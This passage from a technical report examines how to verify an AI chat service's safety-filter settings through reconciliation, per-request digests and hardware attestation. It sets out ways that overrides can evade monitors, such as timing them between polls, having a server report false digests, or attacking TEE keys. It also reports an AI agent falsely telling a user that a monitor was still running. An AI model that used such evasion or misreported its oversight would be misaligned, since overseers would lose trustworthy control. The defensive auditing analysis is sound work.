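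Popular GitOps tools share this weakness. Flux, another open-source tool for Kubernetes, detects drift with a dry run, which shows what would change if Flux applied the recorded settings. Any change counts as drift, according to Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026). For applications installed with Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, Flux uses Helm's stored copy of the last release for the comparison, according to Flux's *Helm Releases*. In both cases Flux examines the objects that Kubernetes stores. If an application reads its threshold only when it starts, it can keep using 0.60 for weeks after the stored value changes to 0.50, and the dry run will not detect the difference.

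A successful deployment is weak evidence that the settings are right. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift with AI agents, notes that bugs and inconsistencies in a cloud provider's interface can leave a new resource with missing or incorrect attributes without an error message.

OpenTelemetry's *Open Agent Management Protocol* comes closer to what the chat service needs. It is a beta specification for managing large numbers of data-collection programs, which it calls agents. Each program can report its effective configuration, meaning the one it currently uses. This may differ from what the management server sent, for instance because the program uses a local configuration instead.

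A program can separately report what happened to the last configuration it received. OpenTelemetry's Python client does this by sending back that configuration's hash and a status. If the chat servers used the protocol, the hash of the new settings would show that 0.50 had arrived. Only the effective configuration would show whether a local override had replaced it.

Programs contact the management server every 30 seconds by default and leave their configuration out of a message if it hasn't changed since the last one. If the message reporting 0.80 were lost, the server would still list 0.60 as the current value. Programs therefore number their messages consecutively, and the server should request a full report when it finds a gap in the numbers.

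The protocol allows a separate supervisor process to send the reports, and doesn't define how the supervisor communicates with the program it controls. A supervisor that reports the file it wrote to disk may be wrong about the value in the program's memory. On the chat servers, the report should come from the same object in memory that the software reads when it handles a request.

### What polling and sampling miss

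Suppose the reconciler polls all 400 servers at once every 15 minutes, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.80 for four minutes. The reconciler detects the override only if a poll happens during those four minutes. If the override lasts d minutes, starts at a random point between polls, and the polls are P minutes apart, then:

P(detected) = min(1, d / P) = 4 / 15 ≈ 27%

About 73% of the time, then, the team never learns of an override that applied to 240,000 requests. If one request in a thousand scores between the two values, the filter lets through 240 requests that it should have blocked.

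Repeated overrides are easier to catch. If an engineer makes a four-minute override at a random time each day for a week, polling every 15 minutes has a 1 − (11/15)⁷, or about 89%, chance of detecting at least one. But someone who knows the schedule can start just after a poll each time and never be caught. Polling at random intervals that average 15 minutes removes this safe window, though it slightly lowers the chance of detecting a single override, to 1 − e^(−4/15), or about 23%.

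Polling more often helps more. Argo CD's default interval is 120 seconds plus up to 60 seconds of random delay, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. A reconciler polling the chat servers that often would catch every four-minute override. Alternatively, each server could keep a list of the digests it has applied since the last poll. The override would then appear in the next poll even if it had already ended, unless the server had restarted and lost the list.

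Checking only some of the servers creates a different gap. Suppose 0.50 is now the only authorised threshold, but four of the 400 servers still apply 0.60. If the reconciler checks 40 servers at random, the chance that it misses all four is:

P(missed) = (360 × 359 × 358 × 357) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 65%

It therefore finds at least one of them about 35% of the time. It would have to check 211 servers for a 95% chance. Repeating the check also works, because a stale server stays stale until someone repairs it. Four separate samples of 40 have about an 82% chance of finding one, and a reconciler that checks a different 40 each time will cover every server in ten polls.

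Sampling servers has little benefit when each one reports only a digest, since 400 digests of 32 bytes each total less than 13 kilobytes. Sampling makes more sense for resource-intensive checks, such as inspecting a server's memory.

### A digest for each request

A poll gives the state of a server at one moment, but the definition of completeness applies to every request. Each server can therefore log the digest of the configuration it applied to each request. To compute the digest, the server can hash its general settings only when they change, then combine that hash with the flag results for the request.

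At 86.4 million requests a day, 32-byte digests take up about 2.8 gigabytes daily. Most requests share a few configurations, so the log can use much less space by giving each distinct digest a short number.

| Method | Four-minute override on all 400 servers | Four servers with a stale threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poll all 400 every 15 minutes | 27% chance of detection | Certain at the next poll |
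| Poll 40 random servers every 15 minutes | 27% chance of detection | 35% per poll, 82% after four polls |
| Report from each server every 30 seconds | Certain within 30 seconds | Certain within 30 seconds |
| Digest logged with each request | 240,000 entries with an unauthorised digest | 10 such entries per second |

Logging the digest with each request has the greatest advantage over polling when changes are small and brief. If an engineer overrides one server for ten seconds, polling every server once every 15 minutes has about a 1% chance of catching it, but the request log gets about 25 entries with the wrong digest. For the four-minute override, logging the digest for only one request in a hundred would be enough, because the log would still have about 2,400 entries.

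The server can also send the digest to the customer with the answer. A customer who saves it has an independent record to compare with the operator's log. But a plain digest can reveal a setting. Someone who knows every setting except the threshold could hash the configuration with each of the 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which digest matches. To prevent this, the operator can add a secret random value to the configuration before hashing and disclose that value to the auditor later.

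Some deployment tools already compute configuration digests. Flux includes a SHA-256 "Config Digest" in the status of each Helm release, along with the digest from the last attempted release. An engineer can use these digests to compare deployments, but they identify the settings Flux supplied, not the ones the application applied to a request. Helm also keeps only five revisions by default, so an operator who expects a yearly audit should copy the digests elsewhere.

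### Reconciling feature flags

A feature flag's result depends on the request, so there is no single correct value to compare. The reconciler can check the flag in two stages.

The team exports the flag's rule set, which includes its rules, percentages, customer segments and prompt texts, and stores the approved export in the repository. The reconciler first compares the export's hash with the hash of the rule set on the flag platform and on every server. This catches an unapproved change to the flag's percentage.

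The reconciler also recomputes what each user should have received for a sample of real requests, because users can get the wrong results even when the running rules match the recorded ones. This requires a log of flag evaluations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events* describes a common format, still in development, in which the software creates an event each time it evaluates a flag. If the chat service evaluated three flags per request, it would create about 259 million events a day. Keeping the events from one request in a thousand would leave about 259,000.

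An event can contain the flag's name, the variant the user received, the user's identifier, the version of the rule set and a reason code. The convention always requires the name but only recommends the last three. The team should check that its software records all three, because the reconciler can't recompute a result without knowing the user and the rules.

For each sampled request, the reconciler loads that version of the rules and evaluates the flag again. Suppose the flag gives 5% of users the new prompt, and a user's identifier hashes to 0.07. That is above 0.05, so the user should get the main prompt. If the log shows the new prompt, the server used different rules or something overrode the result.

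The reconciler should get the facts about the user from an independent source where it can. In the earlier example, a release stopped sending the user's region. A reconciler that recomputed the prompt from the same incomplete facts would get the same wrong prompt, and the check would pass. If it took the region from the customer's account record instead, it would find the mismatch.

It should do this within minutes of the request, because an identifier doesn't record the user's attributes at that time. A customer may change region or segment by next week. Checking promptly also lets the team delete the personal data sooner and keep only the outcome.

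The reason codes can reveal problems that a comparison of rules can't. The code "stale" means a value may be out of date, and "default" means the software fell back to a preset value. A separate error type marks a flag evaluated before the client library was ready. In the earlier outage, when 40 new servers used an old fallback prompt, about 100 of every 1,000 sampled requests would have had one of these codes.

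OpenTelemetry's conventions often recommend logging a variant's name instead of its value, because the value may be long or sensitive. But if a product manager rewrites the text of "prompt B", the events still contain the same name. Adding a digest of the text to each event makes the change detectable without putting the prompt in the log.

### Fields that the comparison ignores

Some settings are supposed to change while a service runs. An autoscaler, for example, adds copies of an application when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. If git specifies two copies and the autoscaler raises the number to five, a strict reconciler will keep resetting it to two.

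The Flux announcement describes an incident of this kind. On a small cluster, git specified many more copies than the autoscaler called for. Each time Flux reconciled, it restored the higher number, and another program added a machine to make room. The autoscaler then reduced the number, and the program removed the idle machine. The cycle repeated at every interval until it became what the announcement calls a SEV2 incident, a label for serious outages.

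Flux now lets an operator list individual fields to ignore, which is better than having to turn off correction for a group of resources or exclude an entire resource. But Flux also stops detecting drift in ignored fields. Suppose someone adds the chat service's threshold to the list because an operations tool adjusts it. If an engineer then raises it to 0.80, Flux reports no drift. If the team later commits 0.50 to git, Flux won't apply the change as long as the other tool owns the field. Flux's command for previewing changes also leaves out ignored fields, so engineers can't use it to find drift in them.

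These lists can easily cover more than their author intended. A Flux rule that doesn't name a target applies to every resource in its group. Argo CD can ignore every field a particular program owns, which may include fields the program takes over later.

An auditor should therefore treat the ignore list as part of the safety configuration and check who approved each entry. Ignoring the number of copies is reasonable because that number rarely affects what the filter blocks. If a tool needs to adjust a threshold, the team can record an allowed range, such as 0.50 to 0.60, and have the reconciler alert on any value outside it.

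### Alerting or correcting

When the reconciler finds a difference, it can report the difference or correct it. For Helm releases, Flux only reports drift in "warn" mode and also corrects it in "enabled" mode. By default, Argo CD doesn't correct changes made on the live system, even with automated syncing on. An operator has to turn on the self-heal option as well, and Argo CD then tries the sync again after five seconds by default.

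A reconciler that corrects drift automatically could have ended the forgotten override at the chat service within minutes, without waking anyone. But it can't distinguish a forgotten override from one that somebody needs. In the 02:10 incident, it would have restored 0.60 while the classifier was still broken, and the on-call engineer might not have understood why the fix kept disappearing.

An engineer in that position will probably turn the reconciler off. With Argo CD, this may be the only way to use the rollback function, which doesn't work on an application with automated syncing. Somebody then has to remember to turn the reconciler back on. An auditor can also misread Argo CD's settings, because self-heal can remain marked "true" while automated syncing is off.

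Changes made outside the recorded process are often legitimate. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews at a major cloud provider, where engineers made emergency fixes by hand. They also tested performance settings by hand, because clicking a button is quicker than writing and deploying code for every trial. Drift arose when nobody copied the result back into the code. The paper's system, NSync, updates the record to match the running system.

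That works well for a scaling factor, but an operator shouldn't let software do it unsupervised for a safety filter, because an unauthorised threshold would become the approved one. The software could propose the change for a person to review. The new entry should also show when the setting took effect. If an engineer raises the threshold on Tuesday and a colleague approves it on Thursday, the record is still incomplete for those two days.

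People stop reading alerts if there are too many. *Demo* (2026), which presents a drift-detection tool called tfdrift, cites industry data suggesting that two-thirds of organisations have measurable drift every week. The paper criticises the built-in check in Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud resources, for listing dangerous and harmless changes together without ranking them. tfdrift sorts changes into four levels of risk instead. The chat service could likewise call the on-call engineer for any change that loosens a filter and put a changed label in a weekly list.

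For the chat service, a sensible rule would be to correct servers that have fallen behind an approved setting and alert on everything else. If engineers must log emergency changes before they take effect, it could also be safe for the reconciler to immediately correct any setting that is looser than the record and has no emergency entry. The 0.80 override would have an entry authorising it until 04:10, so it wouldn't count as drift before then.

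The reconciler should log each correction. If it restores the threshold to 0.60 within seconds and logs nothing, nobody will notice that someone tries to raise the threshold every night. Flux reports each correction, but it logs the detailed list of detected changes only when an operator has turned on debug logging.

Some drift also survives automatic correction. Argo CD doesn't retry a failed sync of the same commit with the same parameters unless the operator has configured retries, so someone may have to intervene in a stalled rollout. It doesn't delete resources removed from git unless the operator tells it to, so if the team removes a file of filter exceptions from the repository, those exceptions can stay in force.

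#### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Automation that applies recorded settings can apply the wrong ones. On the night of 19 October 2025, this caused a major outage of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to the automated system that managed DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses.

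A program called the Planner regularly produced plans specifying which load balancers should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address and began to delete old plans.

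At that moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every network address for the service and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified DNS as the source 50 minutes later and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Problems with other AWS services lasted until the next afternoon. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault.

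The chat service's reconciler could make the same mistake. Suppose it reads version 42 of the settings, with a threshold of 0.60, and then stalls for three minutes. In that time the team releases version 43, which lowers the threshold to 0.50. When the reconciler resumes, it finds servers that don't match version 42 and changes them back to 0.60. The reconciler can prevent this by checking the version and writing the settings in a single operation that fails if a newer version exists. Servers can also prevent it by rejecting version numbers lower than their own.

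Later in the same outage, AWS's load balancers made things worse by running health checks on new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the automation kept removing working servers and putting them back, and eventually it removed capacity across whole data-centre zones. Engineers turned off this automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way.

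A reconciler needs a similar limit. It might correct up to 20 of the 400 servers and then wait for a person. If a bug in the standardisation step makes every server appear to have drifted, the reconciler will disturb 5% of the servers instead of all of them.

### When a server reports the wrong digest

All of these comparisons depend on what the servers report. An attacker who controls a server can apply a value of 0.80 and send the digest for 0.60. Polling more often or sending a digest with every request won't help, because the same server produces every digest.

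A server can also give a false report without an attacker. It might compute the digest from the settings file when the process starts and so miss a later override that changes only the value in memory. The digest might also omit something important, such as the software version, which differed between Knight Capital's servers. In either case, the reconciler will show a match for as long as the fault lasts.

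The reconciler can also fail, and the operator should not rely on a statement that it is running. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its AI agents had wrongly told a user that a monitor was still in place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A better test is to change a harmless setting on one server every day and confirm that an alert arrives.

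Evidence from a different machine makes a false report harder to hide. Since another company hosts the chat service's model, the operator can put a gateway between its servers and that company's. The gateway can hash the system prompt in each request and compare it with the digest the server logged. To hide a false report, the attacker would then have to control the gateway too.

The threshold never passes through the gateway, but it affects which requests the filter blocks. If the classifier runs on its own machines and logs every score, the reconciler can compare the scores with what the chat servers did. With a recorded threshold of 0.60, no request that scored 0.70 should have reached the model. During the four-minute override, about 240 requests that should have been blocked would reach the model, about one per second, so the comparison would reveal the override even if all 400 servers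 reported the correct digest. This check fails if the attacker also controls the classifier's machines, or if no request scores between the recorded threshold and the override. Hardware-signed reports don't depend on traffic, but they require the operator to run the service on machines that can produce them.

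## Using hardware attestation to prove what a server has loaded

Attestation makes it harder for a compromised server to report a false configuration digest. The server runs its software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), as CORDE does, and the processor signs a statement identifying what the TEE loaded. If someone edits the software, the statement changes, and nobody can sign a false one without a key that stays inside the chip.

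A signed attestation statement normally describes what the trusted execution environment (TEE) loaded when it started. AI services fetch many of their prompts and thresholds later, so the operator needs another way to tie those settings to the statement.

### From start-up to an encrypted connection

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in an attestation. The Attester is the server being checked. A Verifier checks the server's evidence, and a Relying Party, such as a customer's software, decides what to do with the result. An Endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the keys in the hardware. A Reference Value Provider supplies the expected measurements, which are hashes of the software and settings a correct server should have.

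For one of the chat service's 400 servers, the procedure could work like this:

1. Publish. The team builds the server's software image and publishes the measurement it should produce.
2. Measure. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, for instance, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. A modified kernel can't hide its own measurement, because the bootloader has already taken it.
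3. Create a key. The server generates a key pair inside the TEE and never releases the private key.
4. Challenge. The Verifier sends the server a new random number, or nonce.
5. Sign. The hardware signs evidence that contains the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the server's public key.
6. Compare. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms the nonce and compares the measurements with the published ones. It also checks that nobody has enabled debugging, which could open the TEE to inspection.
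7. Connect. The customer's software encrypts its requests with the public key from the evidence.

Without the nonce, the operator could replay evidence that a server produced last month. The key is needed because the operator could otherwise pass the challenge to an honest server and send the customer's requests to a different one.

It also matters who acts as Verifier. If the chat service's operator checks its own servers and tells customers only that they passed, customers still have to trust the operator. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to avoid this in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs Cohere's language models for businesses. On AMD processors, a program on the customer's side sends the challenge and checks the evidence, which RFC 9334 calls the background-check model. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts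 a few minutes. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model, because the server shows customers a document that another authority issued.

Cohere's evidence covers the graphics processor (GPU) as well as the main processor. Cohere publishes the expected measurements in signed releases, and on AMD machines the customer's program installs a release only if its signature ties it to a public log.

### A new signature on an old measurement

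Cohere's documentation explains that the platform measures the software during start-up. Its statement that these repeated checks make the result reflect the environment's current state is therefore true of the signature and the nonce, but not necessarily of the software measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a piece of evidence may be much older than the signature, and a nonce can't reveal how much older.

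Suppose a chat server starts on Monday with a threshold of 0.60 and fetches 0.80 from the configuration service on Wednesday. When a Verifier challenges it on Friday, the server returns the new nonce with the measurement taken on Monday. This evidence is genuine and passes every check, even though it doesn't reflect the new threshold.

Some values are not measured even at start-up. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system did not measure environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. A malicious insider could have used one of them, LD_PRELOAD, to load hostile code into the TEE without invalidating the attestation. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and allows only letters, digits and a few symbols such as dots and dashes.

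That fix protects the code, but a similar check on the chat service would not protect its settings, because "0.80" contains only digits and a dot. Trail of Bits recommends measuring all data that a TEE loads or treating it as potentially hostile. An operator can apply this advice to a safety threshold in three ways.

### Restarting with new measured settings

The simplest way to attest settings is to include them in the data that the hardware measures at start-up and to restart the server for every change. CORDE's attestation covers the commands that start each program, so an operator with a similar system could put the threshold in a start-up command. Changing the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 would then change the measurement.

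CORDE downloads the model's files separately from the software image, so the measured image contains the expected hash of each file. A loader compares the downloaded weights and settings with those hashes before the model can start. Replacing the model therefore requires a new image with a new measurement.

Changes to measured data are slow because servers must restart to apply them. If the chat service restarts 20 servers at a time and each batch takes three minutes, a change takes an hour to reach all 400. In the 02:10 incident, the last servers would get the emergency threshold at 03:10, ten minutes after a colleague had fixed the classifier, and removing the threshold would take another hour. Restarting all the servers together would be faster but would interrupt the service. Even raising a feature flag from 5% to 6% of traffic would require a restart if the flag's rules were in the measured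 data.

The Verifier also needs a new expected value for every configuration change. Ten changes a day would add 3,650 values a year, and the Verifier would have to stop accepting each value when its setting expired. Otherwise, the operator could restart a server with last year's threshold and produce evidence that still passed.

This method leaves a gap if the measured program can still fetch a new threshold while it runs. The measurement would then cover only the initial value, not its replacement. An auditor has to read the code, or rely on someone who has, to confirm that the program cannot do this.

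### Adding each setting to a run-time register

Some TEEs also have measurement registers that software can add to while it runs. Cohere's evidence includes four of them on Intel machines, and a similar set from a virtual security chip on AMD machines. Software can't write a chosen value into such a register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash. If r₀ is the value at start-up and s₁, s₂ and so on are the configurations that the server loads, then:

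rₙ = H(rₙ₋₁ ‖ H(sₙ))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The server also keeps an ordinary list of the configurations it has loaded. A Verifier obtains the signed register value, recomputes the chain from the list and checks that the result matches the signed value.

Suppose an engineer raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 for four minutes and then restores it. The register goes from r₁ to r₂ to r₃, and r₃ differs from r₁ even though the threshold is the same. If somebody deletes 0.80 from the list to hide the override, the recomputed chain won't match the register. A Verifier that polls every 15 minutes would therefore detect this override every time, whereas a poll that reads only the current digest has a 27% chance of detecting it.

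A restart resets the register, so an operator could erase the evidence by restarting the server before the next poll. But the server would also create a new encryption key, and the Verifier would detect from the key that part of the history was missing. The Verifier could then treat the period since its last successful poll as unknown.

Extending a register takes almost no time and doesn't interrupt the service. But RFC 9334 notes that a security chip of this kind relies on another component to collect and supply its information. If the chat software applies a threshold without first adding it to the register, the evidence doesn't change. The measured software must therefore extend the register before every change, including changes from local overrides and fallback values.

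A register also records an unauthorised threshold in the same way as an authorised one. The Verifier can discover afterwards that 0.80 was in force without approval, but by then the filter has been letting requests through. The register also records the order of changes but not their times, so a Verifier can determine only that a change happened between two polls.

### Measuring a loader that checks signatures and the log

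The remaining option is to measure the program that loads settings and design it to accept only signed settings that have a log entry. The log-before-effect protocol depends on every server running such a check, and attestation can show that a server started with it. The operator can change a threshold in seconds without a restart, because a new threshold does not change the loader's measurement.

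For the same reason, the loader's measurement is identical whether the threshold is 0.60 or 0.80, so a Verifier that sees only that measurement can't tell which is in force. The loader can fix this by putting the current configuration digest in the part of the evidence reserved for the program's own data, where Cohere's service puts its encryption key. The hardware then signs the digest along with the measurement and the nonce.

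CORDE does something similar for a few of its own settings. The measured software doesn't include the log's public key or the measurements each service expects of the other. Small programs called proxies receive these values at start-up and can't change them afterwards. The proxies compare digests of the values over an attested connection before passing on any traffic.

This method takes more work to build and review. An auditor has to trust the loader, its signature checks and the list of keys it accepts, and any mistake in them affects every later setting. The people who hold the signing keys can still approve a bad threshold.

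Many trusted execution environments (TEEs) have no clock of their own, so someone could still set a server's clock back to keep an expired threshold in force. RFC 9334 describes this problem and a partial remedy, in which a separate party regularly sends out new identifiers. A server includes the latest one in its evidence, so a Verifier can tell if the server has fallen behind.

Disk storage is also outside the TEE. If the loader saves the number of the newest version it has accepted to disk, an operator could restore an old copy of the disk and make the loader accept an old setting again. The loader can avoid this by asking the log for the current version each time it starts and including its own nonce in the request.

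Combining the loader with a register is probably the best choice for the chat service. The loader would reject unapproved settings, and the register would preserve the sequence of settings each server had accepted. A Verifier could compare that sequence with the log and also find stalled rollouts, because a server that never received 0.50 would not have added it to its register.

### The evidence when the threshold becomes 0.80

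Suppose a Verifier challenges all 400 servers at 02:15, five minutes after the on-call engineer asks for the emergency threshold. The table compares a logged change with an attempt to make the same change without a log entry.

| Method | Change with a log entry | Attempt without a log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with measured settings | 20 servers have a new measurement that matches a published value, 20 are restarting and 360 have the old one | The restarted servers have a measurement that nobody has published |
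| Run-time register | All 400 have the usual start-up measurement and a register that matches "0.60, then 0.80" | The same evidence, but the log has no entry for 0.80 |
| Measured loader that reports a digest | All 400 have the usual measurement and a signed digest for 0.80 | All 400 have the usual measurement and a signed digest for 0.60, because the loader rejected the change |

The restart method can stop an unapproved change if customers' software refuses to connect to a server with an unknown measurement. The 20 restarted servers would then receive no requests from those customers. If only the operator's auditor checks the evidence, those servers keep answering requests with the looser filter until someone acts on the result.

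None of the three methods detects the change if an attacker exploits a bug to alter the program's memory. The start-up measurement was correct when the hardware took it, the attacker doesn't extend the register, and the change doesn't involve the loader.

### Systems and their costs

#### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system to an attested safety filter. It considers a developer who offers an AI agent online and claims to protect users with a public guardrail, a program that screens the agent's actions or answers. The developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts.

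Their system measures a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The developer's private agent loads later and isn't measured, but all its inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer, so a user can check, without seeing the agent, that this guardrail ran for that answer. Changing a threshold in the guardrail's configuration would require a new measurement, as in the restart method.

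Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the evidence in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, though the times varied widely between requests.

Signing the evidence took about another 98 milliseconds per answer. A chat server that handles 2.5 requests a second would spend about a quarter of its time producing evidence if it did so one request at a time. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the comparison machine at $0.0104. That ratio would be smaller for most services, because the comparison machine was very small and couldn't have held the enclave.

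The paper states plainly that the proof is only weak evidence of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. The agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper to run its own commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to supply only prompts, which can't execute.

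In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, and the enclave called it over the internet. The evidence proves that the wrapper sent its requests to that company, but an auditor can't tell from it which model or threshold the company used to answer them.

#### CORDE's overhead

CORDE's measured overhead is much lower, but it excludes any slowdown from the trusted execution environment (TEE) itself. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in which an agent repeatedly called outside services. Inside a TEE, the average task took 153.66 seconds without CORDE's logging and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%.

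Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds, and the tasks averaged 18.5 outside calls. The small percentage therefore depends on the tasks being slow, with the model taking up nearly all of the time.

The log ran on three machines and recorded at most about 880 entries a second. That is more than enough for changes to settings, but the chat service handles 1,000 requests a second and would need more than one such log to record each request separately.

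#### An attested gateway

A service that buys its model from another company may send requests through a gateway, which chooses a supplier and a model for each one. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, put the part of the gateway that makes this choice inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They keep the rules for the choice separate from the measured software because prices, suppliers and permissions change more often than code, and each change would otherwise require rebuilding the image.

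The hardware measures the program that interprets the rules. The operator's signed policy arrives later, over the encrypted connection, together with a "contract" from the customer. The contract lists the models and addresses the customer accepts and specifies which ones the gateway may try first and which failures justify switching to another. The gateway does only what both documents allow. For example, if supplier B is a backup for supplier A, the gateway may use B after A times out but may not go straight to B.

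This arrangement deals with the possibility that an operator signs a bad policy, which signatures can't prevent. The chat service could use the same idea for its filter. A customer's contract might set a maximum threshold of 0.60, and the loader would apply either that maximum or the operator's approved value, whichever is stricter. If the operator then approved 0.80 for everyone else, that customer's requests would still get 0.60.

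At the end of each answer, the gateway signs a record of the route it took, the charge and a hash of the full response. The attestation has already tied the signing key to the measured program, so the hardware doesn't have to produce new evidence for each request. Finishing a record took less than 0.4 milliseconds for 95% of responses, compared with about 98 milliseconds for a fresh attestation in Proof-of-Guardrail. The gateway's overall delay at the 95th percentile was 0.442 milliseconds with one request at a time.

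Those timings come from controlled tests of the software. Wang and Tian also ran the gateway on Nitro Enclaves, where it completed 30 live requests, which shows that the design works but not how it performs under load. The supplier's own servers are outside the TEE, so the record proves which address the gateway contacted but not which settings the servers at that address used.

A provider can also sign its answers without a TEE. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that ties each request to its answer, which lets a customer detect changes made by an intermediary company. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove that the provider used particular model weights or added no hidden prompt. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer signed. Attestation adds evidence about the program that holds the signing key.

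#### Commercial confidential inference

The large AI companies are adopting TEEs mainly to protect customers' data. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, which is meant to prevent inspection even by OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI lists the feature as an alpha release and has given no date for general availability. Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in June 2025.

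A provider could use attestation to prove that its staff can't read a customer's prompts and still be free to change the system prompt or the filter. To prove which settings are in use, the provider would have to include them in the evidence by one of the methods above.

Even ordinary software updates are difficult in these designs. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists them among the open challenges. Each update changes the measurement, so customers need a way to learn the new value and decide whether to accept it.

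### Attacks on the hardware

All of this evidence depends on a secret key in the processor. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE, in an attack they named WireTap. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Phala, a company that rents out TEEs, explained to its customers that an attacker with the key can forge evidence that makes a malicious server look genuine. A chat server could then run with any threshold and still produce valid evidence that its threshold is 0.60.

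Phala responded by abandoning SGX for Intel's newer TDX and NVIDIA's equivalent for GPUs. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed on 28 October 2025, affects TDX too. WireTap and another attack, Battering RAM, worked only on machines with DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). TEE.fail takes about three minutes and requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system's kernel.

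Phala (2025) said its cloud customers remained fully protected and didn't need to do anything, but conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. The need for physical access is reassuring against remote hackers, but less so for an auditor who doubts the operator, because an operator with its own data centre can open its own servers. Evidence from rented machines is stronger because the operator would need help from someone at the cloud company to get physical access.

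A Verifier can reduce the risk by accepting evidence only from particular machines. RFC 9334 describes a Verifier that stores the keys of individual devices instead of trusting every chip from a manufacturer. An attacker who stole a key from a machine elsewhere could not then use it to impersonate one of the 400 chat servers. The auditor would still have to confirm that those servers were in a guarded building and that nobody had tampered with them.

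Attackers may also infer secrets from side channels, such as small differences in how long an operation takes. CORDE and the attested gateway exclude these attacks from their security claims, so an auditor who relies on either design has to assess the risk of side-channel attacks separately.

### Servers outside the attested fleet

Attestation covers only the servers that produce it. If 399 chat servers return valid evidence but the load balancer also sends traffic to a forgotten machine with no TEE, the 399 results are correct, but about one request in 400 gets unverified settings. Cohere's design guards against this by having customers encrypt each request to an attested key, which an unattested machine doesn't have. People using an ordinary web browser don't have this protection.

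A breach in autumn 2026 showed why this check matters. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection of its trusted execution environment (TEE). An open-source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic.

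A gateway in front of the TEE can create another vulnerability. Venice, which resells access to AI models, encrypts customers' prompts so that only the TEE can read them. But the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers, even though every attestation would be valid. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

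### Faults in the measured code

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. NEAR AI, another provider of private inference, served its models with an open-source program called SGLang. SGLang has an administrative route for replacing a model's weights while the server runs, and data sent to that route can run as code. NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect such routes. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used a second bug to get through NEAR AI's proxy and then ran malicious code.

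All of this happened inside a TEE that was working as designed. The evidence correctly identified the software, but the software was vulnerable. In the chat service, a flaw like this would let an attacker change the threshold in memory after the start-up checks had passed. The inventory of ways to change a running service should also include the weight-update route, which is meant to replace the model without a restart.

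The code was public, so outsiders could have found the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. Its reviewers noted in August that the routes needed no password, but they missed the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these services, and of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers them.

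Attackers can also change what a TEE loads by means that look legitimate. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the interface that customers use to manage their TEEs. In June, an attacker exploited it to add a script that ran before the customer's software and may have read decrypted secrets. Adding such a script changes any measurement that covers start-up scripts, but customers will notice only if they compare the new value with the expected one.

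### Expected values that outsiders can't reproduce

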